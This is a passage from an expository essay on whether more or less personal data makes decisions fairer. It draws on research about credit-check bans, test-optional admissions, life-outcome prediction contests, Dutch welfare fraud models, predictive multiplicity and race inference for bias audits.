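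A group with worse average credit can lose when employers stop looking at credit. Bartik and Nelson explain that the effect depends on how precise the hidden fact is compared with whatever else the employer knows. Suppose half the candidates in each of two groups would do a job well, and an employer hires anyone with at least a 70% chance of doing so. A good interview raises a candidate's chance to 80% in the first group, but only to 60% in the second, where the employer reads interviews less accurately. If clean credit reports are four times as common among good workers as among bad ones, a clean report would raise that 60% to 86%. Without credit reports, the employer hires nobody from the second group, although the two groups are equally able. Bartik and Nelson estimate that interviews and other screening tools are less precise for Black applicants.

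Two other studies find that the bans helped people with poor credit. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, used a national household survey to identify unemployed people who had recently had trouble meeting their expenses. The bans raised their job-finding rate by about 28%, and those who found jobs kept them longer. Trouble meeting expenses is only a rough guide to who had a bad credit report, but the laws were meant to help people in this position.

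*No More Credit Score*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, combined credit records with employment data for small neighbourhoods. Employment rose among residents of the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but the findings suggest worse results overall for Black workers, people under 22 and people with middling to low scores. We cannot tell from neighbourhood figures whether the residents who got jobs had bad credit.

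These results conflict less than they seem to, because a ban can help people whose reports would have counted against them and still hurt a group whose members relied on good reports to stand out. A Black job seeker in financial trouble belongs to both groups, so neither group's average shows whether the ban helped or hurt him.

Employers also responded to the bans by asking for more education and experience in their job advertisements. So hiding one fact can lead decision-makers to rely on other facts about the individual, as well as on race. But a degree requirement is a crude test that excludes capable people who never went to college.

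### Withheld test scores

Many American colleges stopped requiring admission tests during the Covid pandemic and let applicants decide whether to submit scores. In *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025) examined about 99,000 applications to Dartmouth, an elite college in New Hampshire, from two years when it required scores and two when it did not. Under the optional policy, 46% of applicants withheld their scores.

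The researchers called applicants less advantaged if they were the first in their family to go to college, lived in a neighbourhood with below-median income, or attended a high school in the most disadvantaged fifth. Among less advantaged applicants who scored at least 1420 out of 1600 on the SAT, Dartmouth admitted an estimated 10.2% of those who submitted the score and 2.9% of those who withheld it.

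About 5,000 of the 26,000 applicants who withheld their test scores had sent them to Dartmouth earlier, so Sacerdote and colleagues could see those scores. Admissions officers had not used them. The researchers weighted these 5,000 applicants to represent everyone who withheld a score. This assumes that the 5,000 resembled other applicants with similar scores and backgrounds, and that the spread of scores among applicants stayed the same when tests became optional.

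Applicants with higher scores were also more likely to submit them, which could exaggerate the benefit of submitting. But the gap remains among less advantaged applicants who scored between 1450 and 1490. Dartmouth admitted 7.4% of those who submitted their scores and 2.0% of those who didn't. Applicants still chose whether to submit, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their essays.

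Submitting a good score helped applicants more when the college was unfamiliar with their school, meaning the school had sent it ten or fewer applications over the four years. An admissions officer who has read hundreds of transcripts from one school knows what its top grades mean. Without a score, an excellent student from an unfamiliar school is hard to tell apart from weaker students with the same grades.

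Dartmouth used group information even when it had applicants' test scores. In the years when it required scores, it admitted 8.0% of less advantaged applicants who scored between 1400 and 1440, and 3.8% of other applicants in that range. A score of 1400 is more impressive from a school where few students reach 1200, so admissions officers learned more from the individual score and the group average together than they would have from either alone.

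The optional policy also helped less advantaged applicants with lower scores, who did better when they withheld them. *Test-Optional College Admissions*, which used data from the largest American college application platform for 2018 to 2021, found that elite colleges enrolled more students with lower scores and high grades, especially students from lower-income families and those who were the first in their family to attend college. This is compatible with the Dartmouth results, because optional testing may have moved places from disadvantaged students with high scores to disadvantaged students with low ones. A count of disadvantaged students alone would not show this change. Dartmouth is also a single, very selective college, where one missing fact can matter more than at a college that accepts most applicants.

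### Thin credit files

Even when no facts are banned, some people are judged by coarse averages because their files contain little information. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) compared how well widely used credit scores predicted default for different groups of American consumers, and found the scores noisier for groups that lenders have historically served badly. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the scores were about 10% less predictive for people in the bottom fifth of income than for those with higher incomes.

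The scoring formula could have caused this, since its developers might have fitted it mainly to white and wealthier borrowers. Blattner and Nelson therefore tested models tuned to minority and low-income borrowers, but these were hardly more accurate. The main cause was thin files, which list few past loans or credit cards. One missed payment in such a file makes a person especially hard to assess. In the loan example, an applicant who had always lived with her parents would have no rent record, so the model could give her only the district's 20%. A more sophisticated model would do no better with the same file.

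Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* suggests building fuller and more varied credit files. The study supports this proposal only indirectly. It shows that lenders are less certain about people with thin files, but because it compares existing borrowers, it cannot show what would happen if lenders collected more data about these people. Some would turn out to be better risks than their scores implied, and others worse.

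### Postcodes and free school meals

Some English universities take an applicant's background into account, for example by accepting slightly lower grades from disadvantaged applicants. Universities UK's *Contextual admissions* (2026) explains that universities may consider facts about the individual, such as time in care, as well as the results of the applicant's school or the characteristics of their home area. POLAR, a common area measure, shows how many young people in a neighbourhood go to university.

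An area measure includes some applicants who are not poor and misses some who are. Suppose a university has 1,000 applicants and gives special consideration to the 200 who live in neighbourhoods it counts as disadvantaged. If 40% of those 200 are poor, special consideration goes to 80 poor applicants and 120 who are not poor. If 15% of the other 800 are poor, the university overlooks 120 poor applicants because of where they live.

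The Sutton Trust (2021), an education charity, compared several measures with long-run family income for more than 7,000 children in the Millennium Cohort Study. The number of years a child had been eligible for free school meals was the best available marker of childhood poverty, with a correlation of 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was also less likely than other measures to miss single-parent families and renters. The Sutton Trust advised universities not to use POLAR for individual applicants. Writers for Wonkhe, a higher education news site, went further and argued that universities should use only verified facts about the individual, such as free school meals or household income.

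Universities turned to postcodes at the time because they could not get verified records of free school meals, which another part of government held. This would have been enough even without a law against discrimination or intrusion. Sharing an applicant's record would tell a university that she grew up poor, which she might prefer to keep private, although many applicants would probably accept this for a better chance of a place.

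Free school meal status is still an imperfect guide to poverty. Its correlation of 0.69 with the poverty measure means it accounts for just under half of the variation in that measure, and a family slightly above the income limit may be no better off than one slightly below it. The Sutton Trust's comparison also shows only how well each measure identifies poverty, not whom universities would admit if they switched measures.

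### From employers to software

Employers who cannot see a record may or may not fall back on stereotypes. Removing a fact from a statistical model, however, necessarily moves its predictions some way back toward group averages, because it merges groups that the model used to separate. It is uncertain which of the remaining facts will then count for more and who will be worse off as a result.

The model's inputs need not include race. A manager who reads an application sees the name, but a developer can remove names from the inputs. An auditor can also change one fact in a file and rerun the model to see whether the score changes, which is much harder with a manager. A model trained on real conviction data would probably not exaggerate Black applicants' likelihood of having a conviction, as the employers did. It would probably use the GED, which the employers ignored, to lower the scores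 of everyone who has one. But a model trained on those employers' past callbacks could learn their stereotypes.

Removing race also does not prevent a model from using a new proxy for it. Suppose the lender cannot use race or rent records but knows which supermarket each applicant uses. One supermarket serves 80% of group B and 20% of group A, and the choice of shop has no other connection with repayment. Because 23% of group B and 17% of group A would default, the model estimates a risk of 21.8% for that supermarket's customers and 18.2% for everyone else. A lender with a 19% cutoff would then accept 400 people from group A and 100 from group B. If the lender could use the rent records again, the supermarket data would not improve its estimates, since applicants with the same rent record are equally risky in both groups.

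The research on bans offers little evidence of how often this happens. It covers decisions made mostly by people, although Agan and Starr note that software may have filtered some applications before a manager saw them. Blattner and Nelson studied automated scores, but they compared people with fuller and thinner files and did not observe a lender losing a fact it had used before. Their finding that better models barely helped people with thin files probably also applies to facts hidden by law, unless the model can infer those facts from others. The callback results are a weaker guide to software because they depended on employers' beliefs about race.

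### A decisive test

A lender could answer part of the question without refusing anyone a loan for the sake of research. It would keep making decisions with its full model while researchers trained two more, one that leaves out rent records and one that also leaves out the facts that best predict ethnicity. The researchers would run all three models on the same applicants, and an independent auditor would hold the data on ethnicity.

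The lender would also have to accept a few refused applicants at random to find out which ones would have repaid. In the loan example, accepting 5% of the 400 refused applicants would add 20 loans, at an expected cost of about 37 units out of a profit of 400 units. A real study would need many more applicants, but the cost would remain a similar share of profit.

Such a test would not show how lenders respond to an actual ban, since they might change their cutoffs or buy new data. A regulator could find out by introducing a ban in stages and choosing at random which lenders lose access to rent records first. The regulator would require every lender to log the facts its model used. It would also include some lenders whose staff still decide by hand, to see whether people and software react differently.

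The most informative comparison would be between applicants from groups A and B who have clean rent records and would repay. If both groups lost loans at the same rate because of the ban, lenders would be treating good applicants as average ones regardless of ethnicity. If group B lost loans at a higher rate, and the difference disappeared at lenders that also had to remove the proxies, Strahilevitz's prediction would hold for software as well.

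## Do more facts make judgments of individuals more accurate?

In the invented example, rent records removed about a fifth of the lender's uncertainty about who would default. A real lender could hold hundreds of facts about each applicant. To measure how much such facts improve predictions, researchers have taken large sets of records about real people, withheld their later outcomes, and tried to predict them.

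### Thousands of variables against four

The best-known attempt was the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how 160 teams used data on 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and children and visited homes until the child was nine, which produced 12,942 variables per family. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, eviction, material hardship, a caregiver losing a job, and a caregiver taking part in job training. They could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on families from the other half.

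The score, R², compares a model's errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is what happened to family i, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average in the training data. A model that predicts no better than the average scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1. The rent record in the loan example scores 0.21. According to the review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), the best scores in the Challenge were about 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for grades. No score for the other four outcomes exceeded 0.06.

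The organisers also had an expert build a simple model with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. This model predicted each outcome only slightly less accurately than the best submission, and more accurately than many of the others.

The teams made similar predictions despite using widely varying methods. Salganik and colleagues found that even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the actual outcomes. Nearly all the teams got the same families wrong, usually those whose outcomes were far from average, such as children with unusually high or low grades.

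A score of 0.2 can still be useful. The rent record, with a score of 0.21, cut mistaken refusals from 800 to 230. But that improvement came from a single fact, whereas in the Challenge thousands of variables added little to the first four.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported a similar result in criminal justice in 2018. COMPAS, the tool used in Loomis's sentencing, comes with a 137-item questionnaire. Dressel and Farid's formula used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, and it predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS, with both right roughly two-thirds of the time.

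### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, went back to 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed about the children's grades. They divide a model's expected squared error into two parts:

E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[V(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y | X))²]

X stands for the recorded features, Y for the outcome and f̂ for the fitted model. The first part, called irreducible error, is how much outcomes vary among people with identical files. It is irreducible in the sense that no better model could remove it using the same features, though a new feature might. The second part, called learning error, is how far the model's estimate is from the true average for those people.

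The interviews show that the first kind of error came from events that nothing recorded by age nine could have revealed. Bella had a stable childhood, but after she turned nine her father died, her mother became depressed, and she began to struggle at school. Charles was predicted to have a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75, because he attended online school that term from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned him from the basement.

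Other facts existed at the time but were missing from the file. Lola's grade average was 3.75, against a prediction of 3.04. While her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour had got Lola ready for school each morning. Hennessey's grade average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71. She and her mother fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out. On the survey, Hennessey had answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available.

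Lundberg and colleagues did not find a few missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall. The facts that mattered differed from child to child. This gives some support to offering people a hearing instead of a longer form, since a child or parent could mention a neighbour who helps with the school run, which no sensible form would ask about.

A longer form can also increase learning error, because each added fact leaves fewer similar people to learn from. Suppose an expert cut the Challenge's 12,942 features to 1,000 and modeled only their separate effects and pairwise interactions. The model would still have 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the Challenge supplied training data on 2,121 families. More past cases would reduce only learning error, whereas more features reduce irreducible error but often make the model harder to fit. A lender with 1,000 old files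 could therefore make its forecasts worse by adding a hundred facts to each file.

### Larger tests and language models

These results predate most of the recent progress in AI and cover only a few outcomes. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes for the families when the children were 15. They prepared over 15,000 features and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome.

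The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Cantrell and colleagues also compared each chosen model with a regression on the single most informative feature. The median improvement over that regression was 0.01 across all outcomes and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth.

Some outcomes were much easier to predict, including household income, at 0.53, and the teenager's height, at 0.62. For height, a model with only two features, the child's sex and height percentile at age nine, matched the complex models' 0.62. The complex models had looked better before the researchers added the height percentile, because the best single feature, sex, scored only 0.33. For outcomes that change slowly, an earlier measurement of the same thing can replace most of the other information in the file.

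The study used half the sample, 2,121 families, which limited how much any model could learn from 15,000 features. It also used standard methods and left newer ones, such as models pretrained on many tables of data, for later work.

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers covering the family, work, income, benefits and housing of the whole population, so sample size did not limit them. Others used a survey that also asked about health, values and plans.

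| Data | People in training data with known outcomes | Share of new parents the best model found | Share of its predicted parents who had a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | About 4 million | 64% | 55% |
| Survey | 987 | 66% | 91% |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes the survey model look better. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the register model still made larger errors. Its accuracy hardly improved with more than about 100,000 training cases.

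Most of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child. The contest scored models by F1, which combines the two percentages in the table into a score from 0 to 1. A model that used only people's intentions scored 0.64, and the best survey model, with everything else added, scored 0.76. Only 38% of the survey submissions beat the intentions-only model.

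So one answer from the person was more informative than a very large collection of official records. This is good evidence for asking people directly, but even a short question can be very intrusive. For example, an employer could use this one to avoid paying for maternity leave. People also had little reason to lie in the survey, whereas nearly every loan applicant would say they intend to repay.

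Sivak and colleagues then estimated how much of the remaining error was due to chance. They simulated people for whom having a child depended only on age, partnership, intentions and luck, including the month of conception, miscarriage and failed contraception. Even a model given everything except the luck would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on a sample like the survey. The real models fell well short, so better data might help, although chance also affects jobs, health and relationships in ways the simulation left out.

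Language models have had mixed results on such tasks. In the Dutch contest, a fine-tuned language model scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below the best decision-tree model, which scored 0.59. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues wrote text summaries of 6 million Dutch lives and trained a language model on them. The model predicted births better than a simple demographic benchmark, and it improved when the summaries also included a decision-tree model's prediction.

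Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) got better results in *LifeSentence* with a language model trained on the histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. They cut each history off at a random point and had the model predict the next event, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis. The model predicted the right type of event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%, so most of the gain was in timing. The task is easier than the Challenge's in one respect, because some events follow others almost automatically, as the end of military service follows its start.

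The most favourable evidence for richer context comes from children's writing. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used language models to analyse short essays that children wrote at age 11 about their aspirations. The essays predicted how far the children went in education about as well as their teachers' assessments did, and better than genetic data. Essays, genes and teachers' assessments together explained 38% of the differences in attainment, much more than the Challenge's models explained for any outcome. A conventional model of the same children was about as accurate as the Challenge's models, so the kind of information probably accounts for much of the improvement.

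This is a real gain, and it suggests that ordinary forms miss a lot. But reaching 38% required a child's DNA and a teacher's opinion as well as an essay, and 62% remained unexplained. The children also wrote with nothing at stake. If a lender or a college scored such essays, applicants would soon learn to write whatever scored well.

### When knowing the school is enough

An organisation that wants to help people may not need an accurate forecast for each of them. From 2012 Wisconsin used an early warning system to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. It drew on more than 40 facts, including test scores, race and family income. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that the system ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared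 with about 70% of those it rated high-risk.

They then trained two new models on about 160,000 pupils. One used every feature, while the other used only facts about the school and district, so it gave all pupils in the same setting the same score. For each model, they looked at the 11% of pupils with the lowest scores, the same share that Wisconsin had marked as high-risk. The on-time graduation rate was 61% in the group chosen with individual facts and 68% in the group chosen by school and district alone.

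Whether that difference matters depends on the purpose. Of every 1,000 pupils the individual model selects, 390 will not graduate on time, compared with 320 for the school model. But suppose the available help raises any struggling pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, which is close to Perdomo and colleagues' estimate of the effect of being marked high-risk. Helping 1,000 pupils selected by either model would then produce 50 extra graduates. Their estimate was also compatible with no effect. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that nobody systematically recorded what schools did with the scores, so the Wisconsin education department could not have settled this from its own records.

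The conclusion depends on the help working equally well for both groups, but the groups differed. The individual model selected more boys, and its group had lower attendance and test scores. If tutoring works best for pupils who are far behind, the individual model would be worth more than Perdomo and colleagues suggest. If it works best for those close to the standard, the school model might be more useful. Selecting by school also misses struggling pupils at successful schools, which Perdomo and colleagues recognise as its main drawback.

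Wisconsin's schools are heavily segregated by income and race, and five of its more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Knowing the area is less useful where need is spread out. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) compares ways of offering help to tenants at risk of eviction and finds that predicting individual need reaches substantially more at-risk households when those households are dispersed, even after including the cost of outreach. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, note that researchers have recommended targeting by area for both privacy and effectiveness, which are usually in tension. Achieving both this way seems to depend on a good deal of inequality between areas.

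Even where individual prediction works, improving it may be a poor use of money. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) gives a formula for the share of the neediest people an agency will find when it can examine only some of the population. Suppose the agency is looking for the neediest 20%, can examine 20% of the population, and has a model with an R² of 0.25.

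| Agency's choice | Share of the neediest 20% it finds |
|---|---|
| Examine 20% at random | 20% |
| Examine the 20% with the worst scores (R² = 0.25) | 44% |
| Improve the model to R² = 0.45 | 54% |
| Keep the model and examine 40% | 69% |

Examining twice as many people could cost more than improving the model. But Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found the same general pattern in records of several hundred thousand German jobseekers. Better prediction was most valuable when the agency knew almost nothing or when its model was already nearly perfect. Most existing systems are between these extremes. The first informative fact about a person is therefore worth much more than the fiftieth, and by then the agency might do better to hire another caseworker than to collect more facts.

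*The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) shows that when inequality is high, an agency that delays help to gather more facts and predict need better can do less good than one that acts at once.

All this assumes that examining someone who turns out not to need it does no harm. That is reasonable for job counselling but false for a fraud investigation.

### Interviewers and judges

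In 2013, the psychologists Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathanael Peterson tested whether the extra information people gain from meeting someone improves their predictions about that person. They asked students to predict other students' grades for the coming semester, using background information that was useful and included earlier grades. In some cases the predictors also held an unstructured interview with the other student, and those predictions were less accurate.

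In one version of the experiment, the interviewees secretly chose their answers by a random rule. The interviewers formed impressions just as confidently as they did after honest answers. Dana and his colleagues attribute this to people's ability to make sense of almost anything. Interviewers then give too little weight to better evidence, such as the earlier grades of a weak student they like. When asked, people preferred a random interview to no interview.

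More experienced decision-makers have a similar problem. In 2023 the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could see an algorithm's recommendation and override it. When they overrode it, 90% did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed it. These judges seemed to make better use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, while the rest were more likely to overreact to something striking in the case.

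Extra information can therefore improve a human judgment, but it usually doesn't, because people weigh it badly. In the interview experiment, people gave a whole conversation whatever weight felt right, whereas the model in the Dutch births contest weighted a specific, relevant answer as past cases justified. The tenant's letters about the heating are more like that answer than like the interview, provided the lender has some idea how tenants with such letters go on to pay.

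Neither experiment is evidence against a hearing about what someone deserves. Angelova and her colleagues could score the judges because bail depends largely on what the defendant will do next. A judge's view that Waxton's threat made Woodson less to blame can't be checked against a similar record.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Two Dutch cities built systems to decide which welfare cases to investigate, one with hundreds of inputs and one with very few. Rotterdam used its model until 2021 to rank people on welfare by their risk of breaking the rules. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and described it in 2023. It took 315 inputs, including age, sex, the length of a person's last relationship, how well they spoke Dutch, and caseworkers' impressions of them.

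The model could not read the caseworkers' notes, which might have supplied the context that a form leaves out. The city had reduced some of these notes to whether the caseworker had written anything at all, so praise and criticism counted the same. A note that a woman had turned up neatly dressed for every appointment could have raised her risk score. The journalists also found that being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to push scores up. The people concerned gave up a great deal of privacy, but the model used their information to produce something very like a group average.

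A current language model could read the notes, which would fix the crudest part of this problem, but it would also take in any prejudices the caseworkers had written down.

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its system, Smart Check, used 15 features, left out sex and nationality, and let staff see how each feature contributed to a score. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw followed the project and published their account in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, so the developers reweighted the training data. In a live pilot in 2023, the system instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating, and the city dropped it.

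Smart Check intruded less on applicants, and its simplicity made its faults easier to find, but collecting few facts did not make it fair or accurate. Both systems were trained on past investigations, so the cases they flagged as suspicious depended on whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate and what they had recorded as a breach. Adding or removing features does not correct those records. The systems would first need better training data, for instance from investigating a random sample of cases, which would burden some people who are not suspected of anything.

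### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose two lenders assess the same 1,000 applicants. The first considers only their rent records, and the second considers only whether they have savings. Each lends to 600 people, of whom 30 default.

| Rent record | Savings | Applicants | Would default | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Yes | 450 | 10 | Grants | Grants |
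| Clean | No | 150 | 20 | Grants | Refuses |
| Not clean | Yes | 150 | 20 | Refuses | Grants |
| Not clean | No | 250 | 150 | Refuses | Refuses |

The lenders are equally accurate, but they disagree about 300 people. The first lender gives an applicant with a clean record and no savings a 5% risk of default, and the second gives her 42.5%. Both figures are correct default rates for groups she belongs to.

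More information helps here. A lender with both facts would estimate her risk at 13.3%, below the 15% cutoff. It would accept all 300 of these applicants, reduce mistaken refusals from 230 to 100, and earn about 417 units instead of 400.

However, models that use the same facts can also produce different risk estimates for the same person. When a file contains many features, some applicants have a combination that no earlier borrower had, so the model has to estimate their risk from people who resemble them only in some ways. One model may rely on borrowers with the same rent history, another on borrowers with the same income. If both approaches worked equally well on past cases, there is no reason in the data to prefer either. Which model the lender ends up with can then depend on small accidents, such as which old files the developer used for training.

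Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun measured this in 2020 and called it predictive multiplicity. Using the criminal records that ProPublica had collected to study COMPAS, they found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one could give the opposite prediction for more than 17% of the people. In the Dutch births contest, too, one leading model was right about some people whom another got wrong. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reports a similar problem with payments to poor households. Two standard methods were about equally accurate at predicting how much households consumed, but the payments based on them performed very differently.

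Adding features does not reliably fix this, because each new feature also gives developers more ways to fit the same past cases. A score is the average outcome among people whom one particular model treats as similar to you. Calling it "your risk" is therefore misleading, because it implies that the number is a property of you that a better model would also find.

Scores can still be useful, but this affects who should get a closer look. A lender could train several equally accurate models and refuse applicants automatically only when all the models agree. When they disagree, the lender could ask another question or offer a hearing. This would be one practical way to look for Cen and Raghavan's exceptions. Averaging the models would make a person's score depend less on chance, but accuracy did not improve when Sivak and colleagues combined the leading models in the births contest.

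Agreement between models is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because models can make the same mistakes. In the Dutch registers, all five leading models missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. Similarly, every model without a feature for repairs will refuse the tenant with the broken heating.

### What would settle the point

Most of these studies measure how well a model predicts, but people who argue about data collection want to know how many decisions more data would correct. A lender could test this by giving four models different information about the same applicants. The first would use the applicant's district, and the second would use four facts chosen by experienced loan officers. The third would add the lender's whole file. The fourth would use the same four facts and the applicant's answer to one open question, such as whether anything in her record needs explaining.

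The lender would have to register the models before it knew who repaid, and make the same number of loans under each. It would also have to use the answers in real decisions, since people write differently when money depends on it. At each stage it would count the good payers it refused and the people on whom equally accurate models disagreed. To compare software with people, it could let half its loan officers, chosen at random, read the open answers.

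If the whole file prevented many more mistaken refusals than the four facts, the case for using more information would be strong, at least in lending. If the open answer did as well as the whole file or better, the lender could collect less data and rely more on what applicants say. If neither helped much, the remaining uncertainty might be due to chance or to facts that nobody had thought to record.

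Telling those two apart is the hardest part. Sivak and colleagues could estimate a ceiling for births because doctors know roughly how often couples conceive in a given month. *As good as it gets?* proposes a more general way to estimate how well an outcome could be predicted. For loan defaults, an estimate would have to account for how often borrowers who look equally safe lose a job, fall ill or separate after the loan begins. Lenders could start by asking borrowers who stop paying what happened.

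## Does fairness require data on race, health and other protected traits?

People who say that a fair system needs data on race or health may mean that a decision-maker must know the trait to judge a person correctly, or that an auditor must know it to check whether the system treats groups differently. The lender in the loan example decides without looking at ethnicity, but only someone who knows the applicants' ethnicity could discover that it refuses more of the good payers in group B.

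### One test score with two meanings

Suppose an employer gives 600 applicants a written test and hires anyone with at least a 60% chance of doing the job well. Members of group A take the test in their first language, while members of group B take it in their second and lose marks for mistakes that would not matter in the job.

| Test score | Group A: would do well | Group B: would do well | Both groups together |
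|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 47.5% |
| 60 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 65% |
| 70 | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 80% |

An employer that ignores the group can use only the last column. At every score, it overrates applicants from group A and underrates those from group B. It hires the 400 people who score 60 or more, and 290 of them do well. If it considered the group, it would require a score of 70 from group A and 50 from group B. It would still hire 400 people, but 305 of them would do well.

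In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, Andrus and Villeneuve describe a real case of this kind, software that looks for hate speech without considering who is speaking. The same word may be an insult from an outsider and a joke between friends. But to take the speaker into account, a platform would need to know its users' ethnicity or sexuality, which is an intrusive thing to ask of someone posting a joke.

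One objection is that using the trait is itself unequal treatment. An applicant from group A who scores 60 loses the job to someone from group B who scored 50, only because of his ethnicity. He may well be one of the 50 applicants who would have done well. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to set different cutoffs by race, religion or sex. Defenders of separate cutoffs can reply that a single cutoff is also unequal, because it demands more ability from group B. Both complaints seem to me to describe the table correctly, and more accurate scoring cannot resolve both while ethnicity is the only fact the employer has besides the score.

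A more relevant fact can often replace a protected trait. If language explains the whole difference between the groups, the employer can ask applicants which language they learned first and leave out ethnicity. It would then also correctly judge members of group B who grew up speaking the test's language. Translating the test would be better still.

This remedy isn't always possible, because sometimes nobody knows what the trait stands in for. That is roughly the argument for including sex in COMPAS. The employer would also have no reason to look for a language problem unless someone had first compared how the two groups performed at the same score. So even an organisation that keeps protected traits out of its decisions may need data on them to check whether those decisions are fair.

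### What US agencies do not know

*The Privacy-Bias Tradeoff* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines how nearly fifty years of data minimization affected checks for bias in the US government. The Privacy Act of 1974, passed after Watergate, limits federal agencies to personal information that is relevant and necessary for their work. It also restricts sharing between agencies, partly to prevent a central government database. Since 1980, agencies have usually needed approval from the White House budget office and a round of public comment to add a question to a form.

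In 2021 President Biden ordered agencies to check their programmes for racial and other disparities. Of the 25 agencies whose plans Gupta and colleagues read, 21 said they lacked the demographic data to do so. Gupta and colleagues also studied ten large agencies more closely and found that none systematically collected demographic data that it could link to programme results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed one of the main reasons for agencies to collect the data.

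Agencies have tried six ways round the problem.

| Method | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Link to another agency's records | No new questions | Legal barriers, matching errors |
| Voluntary question on a form | People describe themselves | Those who decline may differ from those who answer |
| Compulsory question on a form | No gaps among applicants | Some people may avoid the programme |
| Survey of a random sample | Few people have to answer | Expensive, especially for small groups |
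| Judgment by sight | Needs no answer | Unreliable |
| Inference from name and address | Cheap, covers nearly everyone | Biased estimates that are hard to check |

The Social Security Administration links its records to Census surveys. The IRS cannot do this routinely, because confidentiality laws bind both it and the Census Bureau. It could ask taxpayers directly, but tax experts fear some people would stop filing returns, even if the staff who choose whom to audit never saw the answers.

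Voluntary questions about race worked badly in a $25 billion relief programme for farmers, where fewer than a third of recipients answered them. The Department of Agriculture's software did not accept a blank, so employees recorded the other recipients' race based on their appearance, which the department had banned in 2011.

It also matters whom an agency asks. The housing department collected demographic data for disaster grants only from people who received help. A lender that collected data only from its borrowers would know, for example, that 340 came from group A and 260 from group B, but it could not tell whether it had refused group B more often or whether fewer people from group B had applied.

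Data minimization is only part of the explanation. The farm programme's guesses came from outdated software, and the Department of Veterans Affairs already collects plenty of demographic data but stores it in scattered systems. Gupta and colleagues also found that some officials and companies resisted collection because they feared embarrassment or lawsuits. Gupta and colleagues want to keep the principle of data minimization, but argue that running a programme fairly can require race data. Biega and Finck similarly argue that keeping data "adequate" can require collecting more of it.

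### Guessing race from a name and address

American lenders face a similar gap, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally stops them from asking about race outside mortgage lending. Auditors therefore often infer it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(surname | race) × P(place | race) × P(race)

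The analyst calculates the product on the right for each racial group, then scales the results to add up to 100%. The formula assumes that, among people of one race, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This assumption is less accurate for broad categories. "Asian", for example, covers people of Indian and Korean descent, who have different surnames and often live in different places.

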